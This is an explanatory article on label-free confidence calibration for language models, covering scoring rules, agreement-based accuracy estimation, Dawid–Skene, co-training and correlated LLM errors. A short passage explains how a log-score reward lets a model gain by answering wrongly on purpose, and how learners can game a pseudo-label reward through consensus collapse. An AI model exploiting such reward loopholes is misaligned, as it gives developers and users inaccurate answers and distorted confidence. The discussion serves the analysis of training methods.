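# How Several Learners Can Estimate Confidence Without Human Annotations

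## What graded confidence is, and what learning it without labels means

In machine learning, a model's confidence in an answer is its estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the answer is correct. Weather forecasters have long published similar probabilities, and much of the mathematics for checking them comes from meteorology. A language model can write its confidence after its answer. Researchers can also compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, or from how often the model repeats an answer when asked again. Confidence is useful only if it tracks how often the model is right. When it does, a user can accept the answers at 0.95 and send the ones at 0.5 to a person for checking.

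Models usually learn good confidence from questions whose answers people have already marked. Marking costs money, and for some questions nobody knows the answer, so researchers have tried using other models instead. Several learners (different models, or copies of one model) estimate confidence from how often they agree, how well they predict one another, how they perform on a joint task, or how their disputes end. But learners with the same wrong belief also agree. The group may learn how reliable it is, or it may only grow more certain of a shared mistake, and its outputs can look the same in both cases.

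This matters most where people cannot check the answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists training without human labels among its research priorities, as a possible way to supervise AI on tasks that are expensive for people to label. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* gives the example of advice on designing an experiment, where feedback arrives only after someone runs the experiment. AISI also warns that some of these methods could lead to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and would like to identify those methods in advance.

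### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers a thousand questions with confidence 0.8. If about 800 of the answers are right, the model is calibrated at that level. Write $c$ for the confidence, and let $y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Calibration then requires

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the model uses. Discrimination is a separate property: how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Confidence that has nothing to do with correctness gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

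For calibration the common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Two other measures need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$. The log score is the average of a penalty that equals $-\ln c$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Lower is better for ECE, the Brier score and the log score.

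Now take three forecasters who each answer the same 20 questions and each get 12 right.

| Forecaster | Stated confidence and results | ECE | Brier | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.9 on ten (six right), 0.6 on ten (six right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Constant | 0.6 on all twenty (twelve right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Sorting | 0.9 on ten (nine right), 0.3 on ten (three right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

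The overconfident forecaster's confidence is 0.3 above its accuracy on the answers at 0.9 and equal to its accuracy on the answers at 0.6. Each group is half of the total, so ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, each of the six correct answers at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each of the four wrong ones adds 0.81. At 0.6, each of the six correct answers adds 0.16 and each of the four wrong ones adds 0.36. The sum is 5.7, and dividing by the 20 answers gives a Brier score of 0.285.

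The constant forecaster has a perfect ECE but doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. A reader with time to check ten of the 20 answers would have to pick them at random, and would find four of the eight errors on average. With the sorting forecaster, the reader could check the ten answers that were given 0.3 and find seven of the eight errors. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) state in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that any predictor that always outputs its own average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about which answers are right.

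The Brier score distinguishes the three forecasters because it combines calibration and discrimination. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the decomposition that meteorologists use, in which the expected score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves. With 60% of answers correct, the uncertainty term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three forecasters. Miscalibration adds 0.045 to the overconfident forecaster's score, while the constant forecaster's score stays at 0.24. Discrimination lowers the sorting forecaster's score by 0.09, to 0.15.

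Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the bins. A wide bin can contain both overconfident and underconfident answers, whose errors cancel out. Lin and colleagues note that the number of bins, and whether they have equal widths or equal numbers of answers, can change which of two methods scores better.

In real systems too, a confidence measure can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of estimating confidence from one trained model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, the best in the comparison, but a very poor ECE of 0.36. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state had an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.55, which is barely better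 than guessing.

Bad calibration is much easier to repair than bad ranking. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the share of a panel of models that voted for the winning answer as confidence. They then applied Platt scaling, which uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit an S-shaped curve from raw scores to probabilities. ECE fell from 0.180 to 0.082, but AUROC stayed at 0.728 because a curve that only rises cannot change the order of the answers. A group of learners that already ranks its answers well therefore needs only a modest number of labels to correct its scale, but rescaling will not help a group that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones.

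### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement has a higher expected penalty. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes this as a game against Nature in which honesty is the best strategy. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 as a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

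The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the forecaster states $q$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is smallest at $q = p$. If the penalty were instead the absolute distance $|q - y|$, its expected value would be $p + q(1-2p)$. This is a straight line in $q$, so the best forecast would always be 0 or 1. Someone who believes an answer is 60% likely to be right would expect a penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. Training on this penalty would teach overconfidence however good the data were.

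The log score is also strictly proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. Confidence of 0.99 in a wrong answer gets a penalty of 4.6 under the log score and just under 1 under Brier. This difference matters when a model chooses its answers as well as its confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a language model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. A model that states its true chance of success $p$ then gets $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher average reward. If the log score replaces Brier, a model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being right gets 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 gets exactly 0. The model trained with the Brier version had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, against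 0.37 for a model that the same team rewarded for correctness alone, and accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%).

All of this assumes that $y$ records the truth. Learners without labels must use something else for $y$, commonly a pseudo-label such as the majority's answer. The algebra still holds, but the best $q$ is now the probability of matching the majority. If the learners share an error, that probability can be close to 1 while the probability of being right is close to 0. When training adjusts the answers as well as the confidence, the learners can earn a perfect score by always agreeing, a failure called consensus collapse.

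### What counts as learning without labels

Papers use words like "unsupervised" and "annotation-free" loosely. Methods described this way fall into three cases, depending on where, if anywhere, they use correct answers.

A method is label-free if it uses no correct answers in training or in later adjustment, though researchers may still use labels to evaluate it afterwards. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) does this with a single model. When a language model is asked whether its own answer is correct, the probability it gives to the word "True" is usually better calibrated than the confidence it states. The method uses that probability as the training signal, and it cut ECE by 56–78% across four small models. *BaseCal* (2026) uses a reference model, a second, fixed model whose confidence the researchers assume to be better calibrated. This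 reference is the base model, the version that existed before developers trained it to follow instructions and chat. BaseCal came close to temperature scaling on two question sets but fell short on others. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a single constant chosen on labelled data. It is a demanding standard despite its simplicity, since *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it was often the most effective of the corrections compared.

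An outcome-supervised method uses known correct answers to reward a result, but nobody annotates how confident the model should have been. Damani and colleagues use a reward of this type. Their model learns when to report a confidence of 0.7, for example, from a scoring rule applied to many right and wrong answers.

The remaining case is label-free training followed by adjustment on labelled data. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) first trained models on more than 560,000 questions to predict how consistently they would answer, which takes no labels. They then adjusted the models on about 1,000 questions with marked answers and reached roughly 98% of the performance they got from using all the labels. This supports the view that most of the learning can happen without labels, although a few are still needed to fix the scale.

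Many systems called multi-agent calibration use correct answers at some stage. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains one agent to pass a confidence along with its answer to the next agent, so that the receiver can decide whether to trust the answer or search again. Both agents' rewards depend on known answers, as does an additional loss that pulls each confidence towards 1 if the answer was right and towards 0 if it was wrong. Huang and colleagues also use correct answers to train their more elaborate calibrator. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) leaves a pool of 18 models unchanged and corrects their stated confidence as results come in. If a model has been right 60% of the time when stating 90% confidence, the method multiplies its stated confidence in that range by about two thirds.

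Armstrong's case also shows that a method can avoid human annotations without being label-free. On programming tasks, running the code against tests shows which answers are right, so the method receives correctness labels without anyone marking the answers. It needs those labels because confidence alone can be a poor guide. On one programming benchmark, when one model was right and another wrong, the more confident model was right less than half the time.

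### Self-consistency, and what other learners could add

The natural baseline for any group of learners is a single model asked repeatedly. Self-consistency is the share of one model's repeated samples that give the same answer. For an answer $a$ and $k$ samples $r_1, \dots, r_k$,

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\,r_j \text{ means the same as } a\,].$$

An answer's self-consistency is the share of samples that agree with it, so if 14 of 20 agree, it is 0.7. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the technique as a way to choose an answer by sampling many chains of reasoning and keeping the conclusion that most of them reach. The share can be used directly as a confidence, and the technique needs no labels or further training.

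The share, though, estimates the probability that the model will produce that answer, and the estimate becomes more precise with more samples. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which uses self-consistency as a training target, states that self-consistency is not a probability of being correct, though it tends to move with correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that the correlation is positive but weak. A model that has picked up a popular misconception may repeat it in 19 samples out of 20, and a thousand more samples would only measure how often it repeats the misconception more precisely.

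The main reason to expect more from several learners than from one is that a different model may not have picked up the same misconception. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this idea with five models of similar size from different developers. They measured how much a model's answers differed in meaning from one another, and how much more they differed from the other models' answers. To keep the comparison fair, they drew two samples from each of the five models and ten from the single model in the baseline. Adding the disagreement between models improved average AUROC on all ten of their main tasks. In a separate test on short factual questions, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (both now old models).

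Disagreement from other models added the most information when a model's own answers varied little. Among the 5% of answers on which a model varied least, other models disagreed clearly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. Some earlier systems consult a second model only when the first one's answers vary. This evidence suggests that they skip the cases where a second model would help most.

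Disagreement is a poor measure of uncertainty when a question has many good answers. Two good summaries of one article may share few sentences, and the method of Hamidieh and colleagues did much worse on summaries than on factual questions. They also point out that disagreement will understate the real uncertainty if all the models learned from similar data. Lin and colleagues raise the same concern about agents with a common training history, whose agreement may reflect correlated errors. Ideally, the learners' answers are conditionally independent, which means that if you already know the true answer, knowing one learner's answer doesn't help you predict another's. If instead two learners make all the same mistakes, asking the second is no better than sampling the first again.

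## When agreement between learners reveals how accurate they are

If at least three learners are conditionally independent, the rates at which they agree with one another are enough to calculate how accurate each one is, even when no correct answers are known. On yes/no questions, two learners that guess will agree about half the time, while two that are usually right will agree much more often because they tend to give the same correct answer.

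In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the standard method for estimating how accurate several judges are from their agreement. They developed it for doctors who had assessed the same patients when nobody had a record of the correct assessments. Researchers later used the method to grade paid online workers, and then classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories.

### Three learners and no answer key

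Suppose three learners answer a long list of yes/no questions, and the true answer is yes for half of them. We code each answer as +1 for yes and −1 for no. Learner $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, whether the true answer is yes or no. We rescale accuracy as $v_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 0 for a learner that guesses at random and 1 for a learner that is always right.

Now multiply two learners' answers to the same question. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, and its average over many questions is

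$$[a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)] - [a_1(1-a_2) + (1-a_1)a_2] = v_1v_2.$$

Conditional independence enters on the left-hand side, where the chance that both learners are right is simply $a_1a_2$. Anyone can measure the average product without knowing the answers. For two learners, though, that is one equation with two unknowns. An average product of 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, and it fits 0.98 and 0.75 just as well. A third learner brings the total to three equations with three unknowns, and then

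$$v_1^2 = \frac{(v_1v_2)(v_1v_3)}{v_2v_3}.$$

For accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the values of $v$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives $v_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $v_1 = 0.8$ and the first accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation recovers the other two exactly. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) proves that at least three learners are needed, even if they err more often on one kind of question than the other. The formula fails if the second or third learner only guesses, because it then divides by zero.

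Given the learners' accuracies, Bayes' rule turns any pattern of votes into a confidence. All three learners are right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 and all three are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006. When they agree, their answer is therefore correct with probability 0.504 / 0.510, or about 99%.

| Votes | Share of questions | Confidence in the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
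| All three agree | 51% | 0.99 |
| Learner 3 disagrees | 23% | 0.94 |
| Learner 2 disagrees | 15% | 0.84 |
| Learner 1 disagrees | 11% | 0.51 |

If confidence were just the share of votes, every split decision would get 0.67. Using the learners' estimated accuracies gives these decisions different confidences, because a vote against the majority counts for more when it comes from the best learner. If the premises hold, the resulting confidences are calibrated without anyone having marked an answer.

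### Two solutions fit equally well

The formula gives $v_1^2$, so $v_1$ could be 0.8 or −0.8. If accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 fit the votes, so do accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with every true answer reversed. Adding questions or learners doesn't remove this ambiguity. Corrada-Emmanuel proves that three independent classifiers always leave exactly two solutions, one of them correct, and that choosing between them requires outside information.

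The usual choice is to assume that more than half of the learners are better than chance, as Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) do in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*. Another option is to use prior knowledge of how common each answer is. Corrada-Emmanuel gives the example of tax records, where most people earn less than $50,000 a year, so the solution in which high earners are the majority must be wrong. This doesn't help when the two answers are equally common.

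In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) sometimes get the missing information from logical constraints. Their classifiers decide whether a noun phrase names a city, an animal and so on, and nothing can be both a city and an animal. If someone reversed all the answers, every phrase correctly labeled as neither would be labeled as both, which breaks the rule. Their method also treats a broken rule as evidence that some classifier made an error. On four real data sets, it estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points. When the constraints don't provide the missing information, the researchers too assume that most classifiers beat chance.

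That assumption seems safe for a competent model on most collections of questions, but less safe on questions chosen because they are misleading. If three learners have accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a set of popular misconceptions, the method will report 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. It will also assign 99% confidence to their unanimous answers when about 1% of those answers are correct.

### Errors that depend on the true answer

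Real learners often err more on one kind of question than on the other, and the simple formula then gives the wrong result. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell ran into this problem in an earlier method, from 2014, which estimates error rates from agreement rates. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the error rates of two classifiers, and $e_{12}$ the rate at which both are wrong. On yes/no questions their agreement rate is always

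$$a_{12} = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2e_{12}.$$

Corrada-Emmanuel accepts this equation but objects to the next step, which replaces $e_{12}$ with $e_1e_2$ for independent classifiers. Independence given the true answer only justifies multiplying the error rates separately within the questions whose answer is yes and within those whose answer is no. The overall error rates can also be multiplied if at least one classifier has the same error rate on both groups.

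As an extreme example, suppose three learners answer every no question correctly and miss half of the yes questions, independently of one another. With equal numbers of yes and no questions, each learner's accuracy is 0.75. Each pair agrees on all of the no questions and half of the yes questions, so the average product is 0.5. This gives $v^2 = 0.5$ and an estimated accuracy of 0.85. The estimate is too high even though conditional independence holds, because all three learners lean towards no, which makes them agree more often.

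Corrada-Emmanuel also objects that the 2014 solution contains a square root. The true error rate on a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers, and a square root will almost never come out as one. This seems less serious than the mistaken multiplication, which doesn't go away with more questions. The square root rules out the solution as an exact account of one particular test, but a statistical estimate only has to approach the truth as the number of questions grows.

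The fix is to remove each learner's lean before comparing answers. In the example each learner says yes to 25% of the questions, so its average answer is −0.5. The covariance of two learners is their average product minus the product of their averages, here 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Its square root is 0.5, which gives the correct accuracy of 0.75. Jaffe and colleagues show that this works in general. Let $\pi_i$ be a classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on yes questions and its accuracy on no questions), and let $b$ be the share of yes questions minus the share of no questions. The covariance of any two classifiers is then $v_iv_j$, with

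$$v_i = \sqrt{1-b^2}\,(2\pi_i - 1).$$

If $b$ is available from elsewhere, as with the known prevalence of a disease, then $v_i$ and the classifier's average answer $\mu_i$ also determine its accuracy on yes questions:

$$\psi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mu_i + v_i\sqrt{\tfrac{1-b}{1+b}}\right).$$

In the example this is ½(1 − 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, which is correct, and the matching formula for no questions gives 1.

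When $b$ is unknown, it can be estimated from the votes of three classifiers at a time. The method subtracts each classifier's average from its answers, multiplies the results across the three classifiers, and averages the products over the questions. Dividing this average by $v_1v_2v_3$ gives $-2b/\sqrt{1-b^2}$, which determines $b$. This step requires the three classifiers to be jointly independent, not just pairwise independent. The error in the estimate of $b$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ questions. Jaffe and colleagues point out that no method could improve on this rate, since even someone who had the true answers to those $n$ questions would face the same sampling error.

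These methods are called spectral because they use the structure of the covariance matrix. An earlier one, by Parisi and colleagues (2014), could rank classifiers without labels but didn't estimate their error rates on each kind of question. Jaffe and colleagues prove that when there are more than two possible answers, averages over single classifiers and pairs of classifiers are no longer enough in general to recover how often each classifier confuses each answer with each of the others.

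### The Dawid–Skene procedure

Dawid and Skene took a different route, which handles any number of answers. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, write out the steps. The procedure starts from a guess about the true answers, such as the majority vote. Treating this guess as the truth, it counts how often learner $k$ gave answer $j$ when the truth was $c$, which gives a table of error rates $\pi^{(k)}_{cj}$, and how common each true answer is, $p_c$. It then uses these numbers to revise the guess. If learner $k$ gave answer $l_{mk}$ to question $m$, the probability that the true answer is $c$ is proportional to

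$$p_c \prod_k \pi^{(k)}_{c\,l_{mk}}.$$

The procedure, an instance of expectation maximization (EM), repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The final probabilities are the confidences, and the multiplication again assumes conditional independence. Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable under the model as the previous round did, but EM can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. A poor first guess can therefore lead to poor estimates, so researchers sometimes start from the spectral estimates instead.

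Jung and Lease tested EM on ten classifiers that research teams had entered in a 2011 competition. The classifiers had judged 16,758 examples, and experts had labeled 1,000 examples for the official evaluation. EM did about as well as a much simpler method. The simpler method builds an artificial answer key by taking the label of one randomly chosen classifier for each example, grades all ten classifiers against that key, and averages the grades over 1,000 keys. It was significantly better than grading the classifiers against the majority vote. For three of the four performance measures, the estimates correlated highly with the classifiers' real scores. This doesn't show that the estimates were close to the real scores, because estimates that were all 10 points too high would correlate just as well.

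### Co-training: using agreement to teach

The methods above estimate the accuracy of existing learners, while co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998, uses agreement to train them. It needs two views of each item. For a web page, one view could be the words on the page and the other the words in links that point to it. People label a few pages and train one classifier on each view. Each classifier then labels the new pages on which it is most confident, and these pseudo-labels become training data for both. If the views are conditionally independent given the true label, one classifier's mistakes act like random noise in the other's training data, so the other can still learn.

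Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001) gave a theoretical reason to train for agreement, by bounding the classifiers' error in terms of how often they disagree. A simple case shows why this works. For two independent learners with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ that don't depend on the true answer, the disagreement rate is

$$e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1) = e_1 + e_2(1-2e_1).$$

If both learners are at least as good as chance, this is never smaller than $e_1$, and by symmetry never smaller than $e_2$. Learners with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 disagree on 26% of questions, and their error rates are 10% and 20%. Two learners are too few to determine accuracy exactly, but they are enough to give an upper limit on error. (There is also a link to information theory, which peer prediction shares.)

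Co-training starts from labelled examples, so it is not label-free. The labels show which of the two mirror-image solutions is right, which agreement alone can't do, and a small number of them may be enough. They don't protect the method from errors that both views share.

### What happens when the learners share an error

The three learners from before, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, might share misconceptions that lead them all to give the same wrong answer on 10% of the questions. If these questions are split evenly between yes and no questions, and nothing changes on the other 90%, the learners' real accuracies fall to 0.81, 0.72 and 0.63.

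Every pair agrees on the shared errors, so the first average product rises from 0.48 to 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 = 0.532. The others rise to 0.388 and 0.316. The formula then gives estimated accuracies of about 0.90, 0.83 and 0.74. All three learners have become less accurate, but the estimate for the best one has hardly changed and the estimates for the other two have risen.

| Votes | Share of questions | Estimated confidence | Actually correct |
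|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 55.9% | 0.99 | 81% |
| Learner 3 disagrees | 20.7% | 0.94 | 94% |
| Learner 2 disagrees | 13.5% | 0.85 | 84% |
| Learner 1 disagrees | 9.9% | 0.59 | 51% |

The confidence for unanimous answers, which make up more than half of the total, is badly wrong. It is also higher than the confidence for answers on which only the weakest learner disagrees, even though the unanimous answers are now less reliable. Rescaling the confidences with an S-shaped curve can't fix this because it keeps their order.

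More unlabelled questions don't help either, because the false accuracies already reproduce the frequency of every voting pattern in the table exactly. They can do so because the method has three numbers to adjust and the votes supply only three independent facts. The limit from co-training also fails, since learner 2 is wrong on 28% of questions but disagrees with learner 1 on only 23%.

Even learners with nothing in common will violate the premise if some questions are harder than others, because they will tend to err on the same ones. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues noted in 2015 that the Dawid–Skene model assumes every question is equally difficult. Suppose three such learners each have an accuracy of 0.95 on an easy half of the questions and 0.65 on a hard half. Their overall accuracy is 0.80, but the formula gives 0.84. It also assigns 99% confidence to unanimous answers, of which 96%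 are correct. This failure is milder than the one a shared misconception causes, and probably more common.

### Models of dependent learners

A fourth learner lets us test for dependence. If the premises hold and $s_{ij}$ is the average product of learners $i$ and $j$, then $s_{12}s_{34}$, $s_{13}s_{24}$ and $s_{14}s_{23}$ must be equal, because each is $v_1v_2v_3v_4$. If we add a fourth learner to the example, with an accuracy of 0.6 on the unaffected questions and the same misconceptions on the rest, the three values are 0.092, 0.081 and 0.077, so at least one premise is false. However, if all four learners had been equally accurate, the three values would have matched despite the shared errors.

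Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, apply comparisons of this kind to large sets of classifiers. Their work was partly motivated by a competition to detect DNA mutations, in which more than 100 classifiers made predictions on more than 100,000 items. Where the organisers had released the true answers, the classifiers fell into groups whose members made similar errors. They write that inferring high accuracy from high correlation "breaks down completely" in such a group. For each pair of classifiers, their method adds up how far the comparisons are from equality, then clusters together the pairs with large totals. On the competition data, this method found strong dependencies without using any labels.

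The model explains the groups through hidden sources. Each classifier is a noisy copy of one source, much as several students might learn from one teacher, so classifiers with the same source can share errors. The model still assumes that the sources themselves are conditionally independent, and that a classifier depends on the truth only through its source. It therefore needs enough independent sources instead of enough independent learners. The 2015 paper proves, in a simplified case, that the totals separate the groups. That guarantee contains a factor of $1 - 3/K$ for $K$ sources, so it is uninformative for three sources or fewer.

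The worst case is when all the learners copy a single source. Suppose the source is right 90% of the time, and the three learners copy it correctly with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their votes look exactly like those of independent learners with these accuracies, so every comparison passes, however many learners there are. But their real accuracies are 0.82, 0.74 and 0.66, because the method has measured how faithfully each learner copies the source. Language models learn from much of the same text and share many of their errors, so this case may be closer to reality for them than separate groups.

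Other approaches replace the independence assumption with a different one. The 2014 method of Platanios, Blum and Mitchell can allow for dependence, but must then assume that the dependence is probably weak.

Corrada-Emmanuel looks for warning signs in the estimates themselves. Suppose that learners 1 and 2 agree on 95% of questions, 1 and 3 on 65%, and 2 and 3 on 60%. The average products are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and the three-learner formula gives the first learner an impossible accuracy of 1.08, so some premise must be false. Grading learners against the majority vote can't expose a false premise this way, because it always produces accuracies between 0 and 1. But a plausible estimate doesn't prove independence, as the example of the shared misconception shows. In experiments on three data sets, Corrada-Emmanuel trained the classifiers on separate features to make them as independent as possible,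 and never saw a test on which their errors were exactly uncorrelated. After discarding the suspicious groups, some of the remaining estimates were within about one percentage point of the truth, but even small correlations could distort the estimates.

Weak learners make this worse. If learner 2 has an accuracy of 0.8 and learner 3 only 0.55, then $v_2v_3$ is 0.06. A slight dependence that raises their agreement from 53% to 56% of questions doubles this product, and the estimated accuracy of learner 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.78. Adding a learner that is barely better than chance to a small group can therefore make the estimates less accurate.

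### Agreement with an ensemble

A less ambitious aim is to estimate the accuracy of one model by comparing it with an ensemble, a collection of models trained for the same task. Yiding Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 that the disagreement between two separately trained copies of a network can predict its error rate, and explained this by the good calibration of ensembles of such networks. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, derive a condition that doesn't mention calibration. On yes/no questions, for a model and a randomly chosen member of the ensemble,

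$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = \Pr(\text{only the member is wrong}) - \Pr(\text{both are wrong}).$$

Agreement undercounts the model's correct answers when only the ensemble member is wrong, and overcounts them when both are wrong. The two effects cancel if exactly half of the ensemble's errors fall on questions the model also gets wrong. If more than half do, agreement overestimates the model's accuracy.

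An ensemble's agreement with a model can equal the model's accuracy even when the ensemble is badly calibrated. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the ensemble's members all give the same answer to each question. The ensemble is wrong on ten questions that the model got right and on ten that it got wrong. The two give the same correct answer on 70 questions and the same wrong answer on ten, so their agreement is 80%, which equals the model's accuracy. But the ensemble's vote share is 100% on every question, while only 80% of its answers are right.

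The condition is hard to use directly because checking how the errors overlap requires the true answers. Chen and colleagues instead try to train ensembles that agree with the model where it is right and disagree with it where it is wrong. Their method flags the questions on which the ensemble's majority differs from the model, gives those questions pseudo-labels that differ from the model's answers, and trains a new ensemble partly on them. Repeating this reveals more of the model's errors. For the method to work, the ensemble must rarely err where the model is right, and it must be either correct or divided on the model's errors that it has not yet flagged. The method also needs labelled data from the original training task, so only the new questions can be unlabelled.

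They tested it on 59 combinations of training and test data. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the model's own average confidence missed its real accuracy by 0.39 on average and the best earlier method missed by 0.12. An ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points missed by only 0.015. Knowing the overall accuracy is still a long way from knowing which answers to trust. On Amazon product reviews, their best estimates of accuracy were within about 0.02 of the truth, but the same method was poor at picking out the individual errors, with an F1 score of 0.43. (F1 is 1 if a method flags every wrong answer and nothing else.)

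## How often language models make the same mistake

Language models violate the assumption of conditional independence because they tend to fail on the same questions and often choose the same wrong answer when they do. If learners fail together but give different wrong answers, the user can still tell from their disagreement that an answer may be wrong. The learners become confident in an error only when most of them give the same wrong answer.

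### Two models, one wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Helm, where 71 models answered questions with three wrong options each, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where 349 models answered questions with up to ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

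Random choice is a low baseline for shared mistakes, since even two people who had never met would choose the same wrong option more often than chance if some wrong options were more tempting than others. But the reason an option is tempting makes little difference to a method that relies on agreement.

More accurate models agreed more often on their errors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong option about 13 percentage points more often than two average models did. Sharing a developer added only about two points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer (seven points) and a shared architecture (eight) mattered more than accuracy (five). Accuracy may have this effect because better models make fewer individual slips, so misleading questions cause a larger share of their remaining errors.

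Kim and colleagues also graded models using a single other model's answers as the answer key. This overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grading model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Pseudo-labels can overestimate accuracy for the same reason.

Some of these shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions, and found that every pair shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict. But at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer on only seven questions, and six of those had a wrong key or more than one correct option. Flawed keys are probably not the main cause of shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical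 estimates and found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of two models. Removing the 5.5% of reference answers that an audit flagged as possibly wrong hardly changed the errors that the models shared.

### High agreement on wrong answers

The best evidence on how well agreement predicts correctness comes from Ding's audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. It mainly covers how one model's answers agree with each other. In the audit, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course put each question to a model 50 times, producing 265,000 samples on 394 questions. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science with four options) and AIME (competition mathematics with whole-number answers). The models were three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

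In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, self-consistency was higher when the majority answer was right. The rank correlations between self-consistency and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. When about half of the answers are right, a rank correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.6, which is not much better than guessing.

The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the lowest of these correlations. On GPQA, it reached at least 80% self-agreement on 77% of the entries (one runner's 50 samples for one question), and its majority answer was wrong on 48% of those entries. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had lower self-agreement on the same questions and was slightly more accurate, with 52% of its majority answers right, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1.

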